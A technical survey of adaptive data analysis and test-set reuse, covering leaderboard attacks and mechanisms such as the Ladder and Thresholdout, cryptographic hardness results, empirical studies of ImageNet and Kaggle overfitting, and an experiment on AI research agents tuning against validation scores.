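The gap was still open in September 2026. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria. For a single criterion, its mechanism's error again works out to about n^(−0.4), and its lower bound is still of order √(log k/n).

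### An attack on the Ladder

The conversion also gives a lower bound for mechanisms like the original Ladder. Hardt calls a leaderboard mechanism faithful if each new value it releases is likely to be within 1/(2√n) of the sample loss. The parameter-free Ladder is faithful, and so is the original Ladder if it does not round its values coarsely.

The majority-vote attack with k queries forces an error of order √(k/n) on any mechanism whose answers stay this close to the sample averages. Through the conversion, an analyst can make about 1/α such queries on a leaderboard with error α. The error α must then be at least about √(1/(αn)), so no faithful mechanism can have a leaderboard error much below n^(−⅓). The noise in the randomised Ladder allows it to do better.

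Without the conversion, the majority-vote attack soon stops getting feedback, because new random classifiers rarely beat the best earlier one. Hardt's shifted version avoids this when the analyst already knows the correct labels on an easy part of the data. The first submission gives wrong labels to all the easy records and random labels to the others. Each later submission corrects more of the easy records and draws new random labels for the others. The total loss keeps falling, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores, and the analyst can work out from each score how well the random labels did.

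The number of updates still limits how much the attack can gain. With a step of 0.01 there are at most about 100 updates, and a vote over 100 random classifiers is right on about 53% of a sample of 10,000 records. The attack gains about 3 points, which is more than the step but much less than the 29 points possible with 10,000 unrestricted scores.

Hardt simulated the plain majority-vote attack with different amounts of Gaussian noise on the scores, repeating each setting 100 times. Noise with three times the standard deviation of a random classifier's score, or about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 records, removed most of the attack's effect. It reduces the edge of each vote by a factor of √10, so by the earlier formula 1,000 random classifiers yield a sample accuracy of about 53% instead of 60%. The simulation suggests that practical leaderboards need less noise than the theorem requires,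 though it tests only one attack.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found a different way to answer less. In their setting, the analyst has a training set to examine freely and can reach a second sample, the holdout, only through a mechanism called Thresholdout. The mechanism has a threshold T and a budget B. For each query, it takes these steps:

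1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It checks whether the difference between them exceeds T, with Laplace noise on the comparison.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average plus noise, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces B by one. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

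The analyst can compute the training average without the mechanism, so step 3 reveals only that the training and holdout averages roughly agree. As in the randomised Ladder, nearly all the privacy loss comes from the rounds that release a new number. The Ladder releases one when a classifier beats the previous best, while Thresholdout does so when the two averages differ too much.

Dwork and colleagues say that a query overfits if its training average differs from its true value by more than α/2. With T = 3α/4 and enough records, every answer is within α of the truth with high probability until the analyst has submitted B overfitting queries. Up to logarithmic factors, the holdout needs about √B/α² records. This size depends on the total number of queries only through logarithms, so that number can be exponential in n.

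The n² limit now applies to the budget. The guarantee holds for any training set, even one that disagrees with the holdout on every query, so an efficient mechanism with a budget well above n² could answer that many arbitrary adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman proved that this is impossible if one-way functions exist. *The Generic Holdout* accordingly describes the method as allowing only quadratically many queries, and proposes a more restricted framework that allows exponentially more.

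### The published experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a common way of building classifiers. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 normally distributed attributes and a random label unrelated to them, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new data.

The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlation with the label has the same sign and a magnitude of at least 1/√n (one standard deviation) on both the training set and the holdout. The analyst then selects the kept attributes with the largest training correlations and lets them vote. With an ordinary holdout and 500 selected attributes, the classifier was right on over 63% of each set.

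This figure is what we would expect by chance. Each attribute has a probability of about 2 × 0.159² of passing the check, so about 500 of the 10,000 should pass. Those that pass have an average correlation of about 0.015 on either set, which is enough for a vote of 500 attributes to reach 63%. The results are similar on both sets, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04. A chance correlation rarely differs by more than 0.04 between the two sets, so Thresholdout returns the training correlation for most checks, and the selection uses almost no information from the holdout. The final classifier does well on the training set but no better than chance on the holdout, and Thresholdout returns the holdout accuracy. Over 100 runs, its estimates were accurate to within the threshold.

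In another experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, with a mean of 0.06 or −0.06 depending on the label. The best possible classifier labels about 61% of such data correctly. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, and the estimates of its accuracy did not overfit.

### The limits of Thresholdout

Even when Thresholdout works as intended, its answers can be wrong by about the threshold, because it returns the training average whenever the gap between the training and holdout averages is smaller than the threshold. A lower threshold gives more precise answers but uses up the budget of B disagreements faster. The mechanism stops when that budget runs out, so the analyst also has to avoid overfitting the training set in too many queries.

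The experiment used lower settings than the proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace. Under the proof's constants, answering 1,000 queries with a budget of 10, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence requires about 17 million holdout records.

Dwork and colleagues also analysed a simpler mechanism, SparseValidate, which tells the analyst only whether a query passes a check on the holdout and stops after B failures. As with the Ladder, the proof relies on counting possible transcripts. There are at most kᴮ, so the holdout averages stay within α of the truth if n is at least B·ln k/α². For the same 1,000 queries, 10 failures and a tolerance of 10 points, that is about 7,000 records. Returning a corrected value to the nearest tenth after each failure raises the number to about 9,000. This bound grows linearly with B, while Thresholdout's grows with √B, so Thresholdout needs fewer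 records only when B is very large.

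## 2016 to 2023: Attackers who do not know the distribution

In the attacks of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman, the analyst builds the distribution from secret keys and therefore knows all of it, while the mechanism sees only a sample. Elder (2016) objected in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* that no real analyst has this advantage, and thought it excessive to worry about "superintelligences disguising themselves as curious seekers of truth".

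Nissim and colleagues point out that the attacks defeat even a mechanism that has the analyst's program, as long as it does not have the random keys. Real data might also contain hidden structure, but an ordinary analyst could discover it only through the mechanism's answers. The mechanism has the data, so it should be able to find that structure too. This gives some hope that an efficient mechanism could answer more than n² queries from an analyst who starts with no extra knowledge.

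### A shared prior

Elder tested this idea by changing the accuracy game. Both players start with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each possible distribution. D is drawn at random from this prior, and neither player sees it. The mechanism then receives n records from D, and the game continues as before.

In this model, the posterior mean replaces the sample average. The mechanism uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible D given the sample, then answers a query q with the average of q(D) under the updated probabilities.

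Elder reworked an example from Dwork and colleagues, in which an analyst adds up the chance errors of many attributes to find a direction in which the sample average is far off. In the original, the records are vectors of Gaussian noise around a centre that only the analyst knows. In Elder's version, the analyst and the mechanism share a prior and neither knows the centre. If each coordinate of the centre has prior variance σ², the posterior mean is the sample average multiplied by n/(n + 1/σ²). For n = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, the mechanism halves the sample average. The remaining uncertainty has variance 1/(n + 1/σ²) in every direction, which is less than 1/n, so the analyst cannot find a direction in which the posterior mean is far off.

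The analyst knows only the prior and answers computed from the sample, so, given the sample, the choice of query adds no information about D. However the analyst chooses a query, the error on it depends only on how much uncertainty the sample leaves about its true answer.

The posterior mean also withstands the majority-vote attack. Suppose there are a million possible records, all labellings of them are equally likely, and the sample contains 10,000 different records. A classifier that is right on 79% of the sample is right on 7,900 records there and, in expectation, on half of the other 990,000, so the posterior mean of its accuracy is 50.3%. The analyst in this attack knows nothing about the labels, but Elder argues that the attack still exploits an imbalance, because sample averages do not account for the public fact that the possible records far outnumber the sample.

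For some priors, answering adaptive queries takes no more records than answering queries fixed in advance. *Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity* (2016) proved this for Dirichlet priors, a standard family of priors over the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes. With such a prior, the posterior mean answers k adaptive queries from about log k/α² records, without added noise.

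### A problem that defeats posterior means

The posterior mean fails when the remaining uncertainty is concentrated on a single query that the analyst can find. In Elder's simplest example, each record consists of n random bits, and its label is the parity of an unknown subset of them, possibly flipped for all records. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible labelling rules. Each record whose label does not already follow from the earlier ones eliminates half of the remaining rules. After n records, with probability just above one half, exactly two rules remain, and they disagree on half of all possible records.

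A classifier that follows one of these two rules has a risk of 0 or 1/2. The posterior mean is 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in both cases. The analyst cannot guess this classifier among 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidates. But an exact posterior mean for a query about a single record reveals whether the mechanism can determine that record's label, and n + 1 such queries reveal everything it can determine. Noise with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) stops this attack, because a query about a single record has a value of order 2⁻ⁿ. Elder proved that a posterior mean with this much noise can answer exponentially many queries on the parity problem.

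Elder then constructed a problem on which neither noise nor rounding is enough. Each record has two parts. The first gives a position in an unknown codeword of an error-correcting code and the bit at that position. The codeword's length is of order n, and with probability of about 1/n the sample leaves exactly two possible codewords, which differ in at least a tenth of their positions. The second part contains tosses of many coins, each with its own unknown bias drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The attack hides questions about the codeword inside questions about the coins.

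1. The analyst picks a position and a coin not used before. The query returns the coin's toss on every record except those at the chosen position, where its value depends on the codeword's bit.
2. The posterior mean of this query lies on a scale of about 8n evenly spaced values, all equally likely because the coin's bias is uniform. It moves up one step if the mechanism does not know the bit, and two steps if it knows that the bit is 1, compared with the case where it knows that the bit is 0.
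3. Each step removes one value from the bottom of the scale and adds one at the top. An accurate mechanism must give low answers at the bottom and high answers at the top, whatever noise or rounding it applies. Each step therefore changes the chance of an answer below one half by about 1/(8n).
4. Detecting such a small change takes about n² log n queries with new coins. Repeating this for every position takes about n³ log n queries and reveals the two remaining codewords.
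5. The final query asks how well one of these codewords agrees with the true one. The answer is wrong by at least 1/20 at least half the time.

The probability that two codewords remain is only about 1/n, so the analyst repeats the attack on about n independent copies of the problem, using about n⁴ log n queries in total. The attack defeats every mechanism whose answer is a (possibly random) function of the query's prior distribution and posterior mean. It also defeats the Bayesian version of private multiplicative weights.

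This result is much weaker than the n² limit because it covers only one family of mechanisms and leaves room for a mechanism to answer far more than n² queries. Elder notes that a mechanism could answer accurately on this problem by handling the codeword and the coins separately, although it is hard to turn that into a general method. The problem also requires records of about n⁴ bits, which is at least 100 million bits per record for a sample of 100. Elder concludes that adaptive analysis as researchers practise it might be easier than the earlier limits suggested.

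### The balanced adversary

In 2023 Nissim and colleagues proved the n² limit for analysts who initially know no more about the distribution D than the mechanism does. They split the attacker, which they call a balanced adversary, into two algorithms. The sampler chooses D and gives the mechanism its n records, and the analyst asks the queries without receiving any information from the sampler.

Both programs are public, so the mechanism and the analyst know how the sampler chooses D, but not its random choices. The sampler's program serves as Elder's shared prior, except that the sampler must be efficient.

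This analyst cannot use private-key encryption because it doesn't have the keys stored in the records. Public-key encryption removes this problem because anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. The sampler could generate 2000n pairs of keys and write all the public keys into every record, next to that record's own secret key. But the records would then be very long, and the attack would not apply to mechanisms for shorter records.

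Identity-based encryption, which Adi Shamir proposed in 1984, replaces the long list with one master public key. Anyone with this key can encrypt a message to an identity, such as an email address, and only the secret key issued for that identity can decrypt it. In a scheme by Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg, key length grows only logarithmically with the number of identities.

1. The sampler generates a master public key and a secret key for each identity j from 1 to 2000n. The distribution is uniform over the records (j, master public key, secret key of j).
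2. For each bit of the master public key, the analyst asks for the average value of that bit. The bit is the same in every record, so the true answer is 0 or 1, and the analyst rounds the mechanism's answer to recover it.
3. The analyst runs Steinke and Ullman's attack. To hide the value of a query at point j, it encrypts that value to identity j.
4. On a record with identity j, the query decrypts the j-th ciphertext with the secret key in that record.

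The mechanism cannot keep the master public key from the analyst, because a wrong answer in step 2 already counts as a failure. The analyst has no information about D that the mechanism lacks, since every record in the sample contains the master public key. The mechanism also has the secret keys of its sample points, while the analyst has no secret keys.

The attack needs on the order of n² queries plus one for each bit of the master key, about as many as before. It makes every efficient mechanism err by more than 0.1, on queries with values between −1 and 1, with probability at least 3/4 minus a negligible amount. As in the earlier theorems, the record length needs to grow only as a small power of n.

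The rest of the proof follows Hardt and Ullman's. Because the identity-based encryption is secure, an efficient mechanism must behave like a natural one, and Steinke and Ullman's attack defeats every natural mechanism.

Elder had described an early version of this idea, by Nissim and Stemmer, and objected that it "just hides the same information-asymmetric attack behind a computational barrier". A mechanism with unlimited time could decrypt every ciphertext by brute force and answer exactly. But the theorem is about efficient mechanisms, which cannot do this.

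### Why the attack needs public keys

The new theorem assumes more than the existence of one-way functions. Nissim and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any efficient balanced adversary that shares two properties with all the known attacks:

- The analyst can work out the true answer to its last query. In the attack above, it can do so because it chose the values that it encrypted.
- If the mechanism reports sample averages until the last query, no efficient method can reliably answer that query from the earlier queries and answers.

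Any such adversary provides a way to do key agreement, the basic task of public-key cryptography. In key agreement, two people, Alice and Bob, start with no shared secret, exchange messages that anyone can read, and end up sharing a secret that no efficient eavesdropper can work out.

1. Alice runs the sampler, draws n records from the distribution and sets aside another n.
2. Bob runs the analyst and sends each query to Alice, who replies with the average over her first n records.
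3. After the last query, Alice estimates its true answer from the records she set aside, and Bob works it out from the analyst's notes. They now have nearly the same number.

An eavesdropper sees every query and reply. If an efficient eavesdropper could reliably estimate the final number, a mechanism could report sample averages until the last query and then answer that query with the eavesdropper's method. The second property rules out such a mechanism, so no such eavesdropper exists. Alice's and Bob's numbers agree only approximately at this stage, and an eavesdropper may still guess well about a quarter of the time, but standard techniques turn such a protocol into a fully secure one.

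In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that key agreement cannot be built from one-way functions by any construction that uses the function only as a black box. An attack that had the two properties and assumed only one-way functions would therefore be a breakthrough in cryptography. Nissim and colleagues leave open whether a different kind of attack could succeed under that weaker assumption. If public-key cryptography turned out to be impossible, an efficient mechanism might answer more than n² queries from analysts who don't know the distribution.

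The same argument limits attacks on mechanisms that have unlimited computing power. No key agreement is secure against an eavesdropper with such power. Given the messages, Alice's private information is independent of Bob's, so the messages alone reveal anything the two can reliably agree on. No balanced adversary with the two properties can therefore defeat every mechanism. Steinke and Ullman's unconditional attack with a one-time pad defeats every mechanism, but its analyst has to know the pad.

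| Attack | Does the analyst know D? | Mechanisms defeated | Queries, ignoring logarithms | Bits per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and Ullman, with encryption | Yes | All efficient mechanisms | n² | A small power of n |
| Steinke and Ullman, with a one-time pad | Yes | All mechanisms | n² | About n² |
| Elder | No | Those that answer with a function of the posterior mean | n⁴ | About n⁴ |
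| Nissim and colleagues | No | All efficient mechanisms | n² | A small power of n |

Nissim and colleagues left open whether a mechanism with unlimited computing power can answer exponentially many queries on records of any length when the analyst doesn't know the distribution D.

### What the assumptions amount to

The theorems of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman depend on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could invert every function that is easy to compute. A proof that P ≠ NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case.

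The existence of one-way functions is about as weak as a cryptographic assumption can be, since the security of almost any cryptographic tool implies it. The theorems don't depend on a particular function, so they would still hold if some ciphers were broken, as long as a one-way function exists.

Public-key cryptography needs problems with more structure, and it has fewer candidates. Döttling and Garg's scheme is secure if factoring is hard, or if it is hard to solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to compute g^(ab) from g, g^a and g^b in a suitable group. If someone solved both problems efficiently, the scheme's security proof would no longer apply, but the theorem would still hold for any other secure identity-based scheme with keys of suitable length. The version of the attack that lists 2000n public keys in each record works with any secure public-key encryption scheme.

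In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in particular algorithms, which they did not name. These weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards or the general assumptions that one-way functions and secure public-key encryption exist.

### A limit on memory

*On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues, 2023) proved that the limit in the hardness theorems also holds for a mechanism that starts with a complete description of D instead of n records, but can keep only s bits. The mechanism compresses the description into a summary of that size and answers k adaptive queries from the summary alone. It may store n random records or anything else that it can compute efficiently from D.

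They proved that an efficient mechanism must store a summary at least about √k times the length of a record to answer k queries to within 0.1. A mechanism with room for n records can therefore answer only about n² queries, even if it collects a larger sample.

The earlier proofs do not cover this case, because a mechanism that sees all the keys could store a few bits of each one, or combinations of several keys. Ordinary encryption guarantees nothing once part of a key has leaked. In Dinur and colleagues' attack, the analyst waits until the summary is complete, then picks a random hash function for each key and encrypts the queries with the hashed keys, which are a tenth as long as the originals. The queries include the hash functions, so anyone with a full key can still decrypt.

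The mechanism could not prepare for these hash functions when it wrote the summary. If each key has λ bits, a summary of s bits therefore exposes at most 2s/λ + 4 keys. For example, a summary large enough to hold 1,000 keys exposes at most 2,004, while storing whole keys would expose 1,000. The mechanism can learn nothing useful from the ciphertexts for the other keys, so it is in much the same position as one that received only a small sample, and Steinke and Ullman's attack works. The proof relies on the standard assumption that encryption can be secure even against attackers with help computed in advance.

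A complete description of D is only a constant factor longer than the theorem's memory limit. With enough memory to hold it, the mechanism could store every key and answer any number of queries.

Elder's objection still applies to this result. The mechanism and the analyst start with the same information about D, but the analyst keeps all the keys while the mechanism has to discard most of them. Nissim and colleagues therefore classify it as an unbalanced attack.

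## 2019 to 2026: What reuse has done in competitions, benchmarks and automated research

The hardness theorems do not show what happens when ordinary researchers reuse a test set. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had published hundreds of results on it, and Feldman and colleagues thought it likely that tuning experiments had added thousands of further queries. On a yes/no task with 50,000 records, the majority-vote attack can gain 10 points of false accuracy with 5,000 queries. If the gains on ImageNet were false in the same way, they would disappear on new images.

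### New test sets for two old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students followed the original instructions to select 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from. For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Crowd workers picked out those that showed the right object, and 10,000 went into the new test set. The researchers then ran published models from about a decade of work on the old and new images.

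Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide such a loss into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the old test set and its true accuracy on the old distribution.
- The distribution gap is the difference between its true accuracies on the old and new distributions.
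- The remainder is sampling error on the new test set, which is at most about 1 point for 10,000 images at 95% confidence.

Sampling error is too small to explain the losses. To separate the other two explanations, the researchers compared older and newer models, assuming that the newer ones had more chance to adapt to the old test set. If adaptation had caused the losses, newer models should have lost more. They lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

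Slopes above 1 are only weak evidence against adaptation, because harder images alone would produce them. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which a classifier labels an image correctly with probability Φ(classifier's skill − image's difficulty). If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier, so a classifier near 100% accuracy loses few points and one near 50% loses many. An adaptivity gap that grew over the years would make the fall in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) larger for the newer, better classifiers.

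| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Fall in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, weakest listed | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by the same amount for the best and worst models. On ImageNet, it falls slightly more for the best model. If that model's accuracy had fallen only as much as AlexNet's, it would have scored 1.5 points higher on the new test set. That difference could reflect a small adaptivity gap, but sampling error could also explain most of it.

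The researchers also showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had selected their images. Compared with the original validation set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set closest to the original in selection frequency, 3.2 points lower on an intermediate set, and 2.1 points higher on the set of images that workers selected most often.

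Comparing models cannot reveal a loss that adaptation causes equally in all of them. Recht and colleagues note that testing for such a loss would probably take a new sample from exactly the same distribution, which they did not have.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions provide a second sample from the same distribution, because Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into public and private parts. Participants submit predictions for every record but see only their public scores until the competition ends, so a systematic difference between public and private scores directly estimates the adaptivity gap.

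In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely, at three levels of detail, at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy.

1. They plotted public against private accuracy for all submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, where the two are equal.
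2. They repeated this for the tenth of submissions with the highest public accuracy. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about 1 point. In a speech recognition competition, the difference was about as large in the opposite direction.
3. They calculated how often a random split of a submission's mistakes would give a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the biggest competitions. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission.

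The third result is what mild adaptation would produce, although the calculation treats submissions as independent and many come from similar software. With hundreds of thousands of test records, even a tiny gap is also unlikely under that calculation. The Allstate competition received 24,532 submissions, scored on a public set of 59,657 records. A single attacker using majority voting with as many queries would gain about 20 points on a yes/no task of that size.

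Five of the 34 competitions had clearly larger average gaps. In one, the organiser confirmed that the public and private parts did not come from the same distribution. Another had about 4,000 test records from only seven people. The other three each had a public or private part with 90 to 209 records. From this pattern, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 records as a reasonable minimum for a test set. The 86 competitions with other scoring rules looked similar, but Kaggle had not released the data needed to compute error bars for them.

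Individual teams did overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. It said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

### How this bears on the theorems

These results do not contradict the hardness theorems, because a hundred well-behaved competitions cannot refute a worst-case statement.

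The competitions also had far too few submissions to come near the n² limit. The speech recognition competition received 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public records, for which n² is about 10 million and the published attack needs about 4 million times as many queries. The competition does test reuse with more queries than records, where plain sample averages have no useful worst-case guarantee and a majority-vote attacker on a yes/no task would reach 99% on the public set. Actual participants' scores were off by about a point.

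The Kaggle data are good evidence about how often ordinary reuse does serious damage at the sample sizes and query counts that occurred. They are weaker evidence about benchmarks with no private set, because Kaggle bases its final ranking on private scores, which gives participants a reason not to exploit the public ones. The data also cover only the kinds of analyst that entered these competitions, which in 2019 were people.

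### Evidence since 2019

Later writers have drawn different lessons from Kaggle. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies to support the view that overfitting was not the main problem. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of fifteen years of competitions, presents the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores and warns that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. These examples do not show how common large gaps are, so the review does not overturn the earlier result.

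The clearest new evidence of harm comes from hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings of a learning algorithm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs and measured how much worse the final setting was, on separate test data, than the best setting selected earlier in the same run. Excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could gain almost nothing, about 60% showed no such loss, and about 10% ended with a setting worse than the one they began with. In two of the collections, more than 15% of runs ended worse than they began. The problem was most serious with little data.

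Those runs used random search or a fixed grid, so the candidates did not depend on earlier scores. The harm came from picking the best of many noisy scores, which also happens when every classifier is fixed in advance. On the effect of adaptivity itself, Schneider and colleagues cite Schröder and co-authors, who compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 data sets. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose each setting, overfitted the validation data more but still found slightly better models.

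By 2024, the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. They describe score reporting as a slow leak of the test set. With only 100 tasks, the score of a system that solves half of them has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from chance alone.

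### Similar models make the same mistakes

One explanation of why ordinary reuse does so little damage is that participants in effect simulate the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggest. Another is that the models in use resemble one another. When classifiers make the same mistakes, their sample errors deviate from their true errors together, so the union bound is loose.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, turned this into a theorem. Take k classifiers fixed in advance, and call two of them η-similar if their losses agree on a share η of the distribution. Let N be the number of reference classifiers needed so that each of the k is η-similar to one reference with the same or a lower risk and to one with the same or a higher risk. The probability that any of the k sample averages is off by α or more is then at most

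2N·exp(−nα²/2) + 2k·exp( −(nα/4)·ln(1 + α/(4(1 − η))) ).

The first term counts only the references. The second counts all k classifiers, but it shrinks rapidly as η approaches 1.

The researchers compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if models with the same accuracies made mistakes independently. By an exact calculation, a test set of 50,000 images can score 257,397 models of average accuracy to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, if nothing is known about their similarity. With the measured similarity, the number of models rises about fourfold, to a million.

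That figure is for models fixed in advance. For an adaptive analyst, Mania and colleagues apply the theorem to the tree of about (n + 1)ᵏ classifiers that the analyst might submit. If about (n + 1)^√k references cover the tree, the error of plain sample averages falls from about √(k/n) to about k^¼/√n, the same order as the error with Gaussian noise.

This requires much higher similarity than anyone has observed. For k = 1,000 and an error of 0.1, which takes about 150,000 records, the formula requires η to be about 0.999, but the measured average is 0.85. The references must also cover every classifier that the analyst would have submitted after different scores, and nobody can measure that coverage from published models. The result explains why the number of models tested on ImageNet matters less than a simple count suggests, but it does not yet explain why adaptive reuse is safe.

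### Many classes

With m equally likely classes, a random guess is right only once in m times, so each score reveals less about which labels are correct than it does on a yes/no task. Feldman and colleagues proved that, on a suitable distribution, no analyst who starts without information about the labels can gain more than about

max( √(k/(mn)), k/n )

over random guessing from k scores, ignoring logarithms. While k is below n/m, the same gain takes about m times as many queries as on a yes/no task. Their own efficient attack gains about √(k/(m²n)). *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) settled how much overfitting is possible, with efficient attacks that match the upper bound up to logarithms.

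ImageNet has n/m = 50 test examples per class. After about 50 queries, the larger term in the bound is k/n, which doesn't depend on the number of classes. At 5,000 queries that term is 10 percentage points before the logarithmic factor is included, so the theorem guarantees little for ImageNet at realistic query counts.

In an experiment, Feldman and colleagues gave the attacker the predictions of an ordinary ImageNet model with an accuracy of about 75%. The attacker can then ignore every class outside the model's top few guesses for each image. If only the top two remain, the task is close to a yes/no task. The best attack gained about 3 percentage points with 5,000 queries, compared with 10 on a true yes/no task of the same size. They add that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident.

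### Analysts who forget

In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt limit what the analyst remembers. Each answer updates the analyst's internal state, which determines the next query. The queries are fixed in advance if the state never changes, and the analyst is fully adaptive if the state can change in any way.

They study two kinds of analyst between these extremes. A progressive analyst gives more weight to recent answers, and each new answer multiplies the influence of the earlier ones by a factor λ. With λ = 0.9, an answer's influence falls below 1% of its original size after 44 queries. For any constant λ below 1, the error is of the same order as for queries fixed in advance. A conservative analyst gives more weight to early answers and reacts less to each new one. If the reaction fades slowly enough, the error bound rises to about k^¼/√n,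 the order of the Gaussian mechanism's error.

Forgetting earlier scores would stop the known attacks, because the majority vote uses all k scores equally and Steinke and Ullman's analyst keeps a running score for every record. The assumption that analysts forget fits an iterative algorithm such as gradient descent fairly well. It is harder to justify for a research community, which publishes its best results and builds on them for years.

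### Few rounds of adaptivity

If an analyst asks k queries in r batches, splitting the sample of n points into one block per batch gives an error of about √(r·log k/n). For a million queries, ignoring constants, this error is smaller than that from adding Gaussian noise to the answers for up to about 70 batches.

To choose between them, the analyst has to know r in advance. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, which appeared at a conference in 2024 and online again in 2026, presents AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper bound on r from the analysis code in three steps.

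1. It draws a graph whose nodes are the program's variables, with an arrow wherever one variable can affect another, either through its value or by deciding which part of the program runs.
2. It bounds how many times the program can assign each variable, for example from the length of a loop.
3. It looks for the walk through the graph that passes through the most query results, visiting no variable more often than its bound allows. The number of query results on that walk is the bound on r.

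A program that measures 400 correlations in a loop and then tests one classifier built from all of them has two rounds (r = 2), because the correlations do not depend on one another. In the published experiment, splitting the sample gave the lowest error for this program, while adding Gaussian noise reduced the error of a program with 400 rounds.

Knowing r helps only if the analyst then switches to a suitable mechanism. AdaptFun also requires the whole analysis to be written as a program, so it can't be used when a person decides what to try after seeing each score.

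### AI research agents

AI agents now edit training code, train a model, read its validation score and try again on their own, sometimes hundreds of times in a run. Researchers can reset an agent completely, so they can measure how much the final model depends on the validation data.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) tested whether a short prompt is enough to reproduce a model found by searching on validation scores. The experiment used agents based on Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Its eight data sets included tables, images and text, and the validation sets for the classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 records. An explorer agent searched for good models using validation scores. Whenever it found a new best model, a second agent condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments). A third agent,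 the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model.

With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. With an empty prompt it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, and a 16-token prompt was enough to preserve its performance.

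The argument from short prompts to accurate scores is the union bound again. There are at most Vᴮ⁺¹ prompts of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V, and each one leads to a model that does not otherwise depend on the validation data. The error for the reproducer's model is therefore at most

√( ((B + 1)·ln V + ln(2/β)) / 2n )

with probability 1 − β. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation records, this is about 20 points, and with 50,000 records about 6. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. It also covers only the reproducer's model. That the explorer's own score is accurate is an inference from the close match between the two.

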